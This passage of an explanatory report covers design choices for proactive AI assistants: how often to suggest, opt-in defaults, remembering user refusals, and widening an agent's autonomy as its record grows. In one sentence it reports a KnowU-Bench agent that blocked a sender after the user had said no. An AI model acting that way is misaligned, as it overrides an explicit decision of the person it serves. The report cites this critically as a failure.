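The evidence is strongest for making fewer suggestions by default, at least in code editors, where Cursor and GitHub both measured the effect on live users. The evidence for giving users a frequency setting is weaker. Some GitHub users found its suggestions too eager, while others wanted them immediately and continuously. GitHub has added settings and was exploring automatic adaptation to each programmer, but reports no results for either. Liu and colleagues recommend letting people switch between automatic help, offers that need consent, and help only on request, but they didn't test these modes. In interviews, 22 of their participants liked the system taking the initiative and 3 wanted more control.

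Opt-in is hard to evaluate by comparing people who switched an assistant on with people who didn't, because those who choose it probably like such help already. It is still a sensible default for access to email or health information, where a single unwelcome suggestion can do lasting harm. No controlled test supports quiet display either, but it would make mistakes less harmful, since a suggestion that disappears unread does little damage unless it was urgent.

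An assistant that remembers refusals should distinguish instructions from dismissals. If Helen says she never wants hotel suggestions, the assistant should obey at once and indefinitely, without needing statistics. Swiping a suggestion away is weaker evidence, and its influence should fade with time, as it does in Xuan and colleagues' system. Some agents fail to obey even explicit refusals, like the one in KnowU-Bench that blocked a sender after the user had said no.

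Participants in the study of workplace agents suggested giving an agent more freedom as it builds a good record. The idea is attractive, but building that record takes a long time. Suppose Helen's assistant has proposed 20 changes to her calendar and she has approved them all. At the usual 95% confidence level, she could still reject as many as 14% of future changes. That rate might be acceptable for moving a reminder, but not for cancelling a client meeting. The record also applies only to the kind of action she approved, and it means little if she pressed "yes" without reading.
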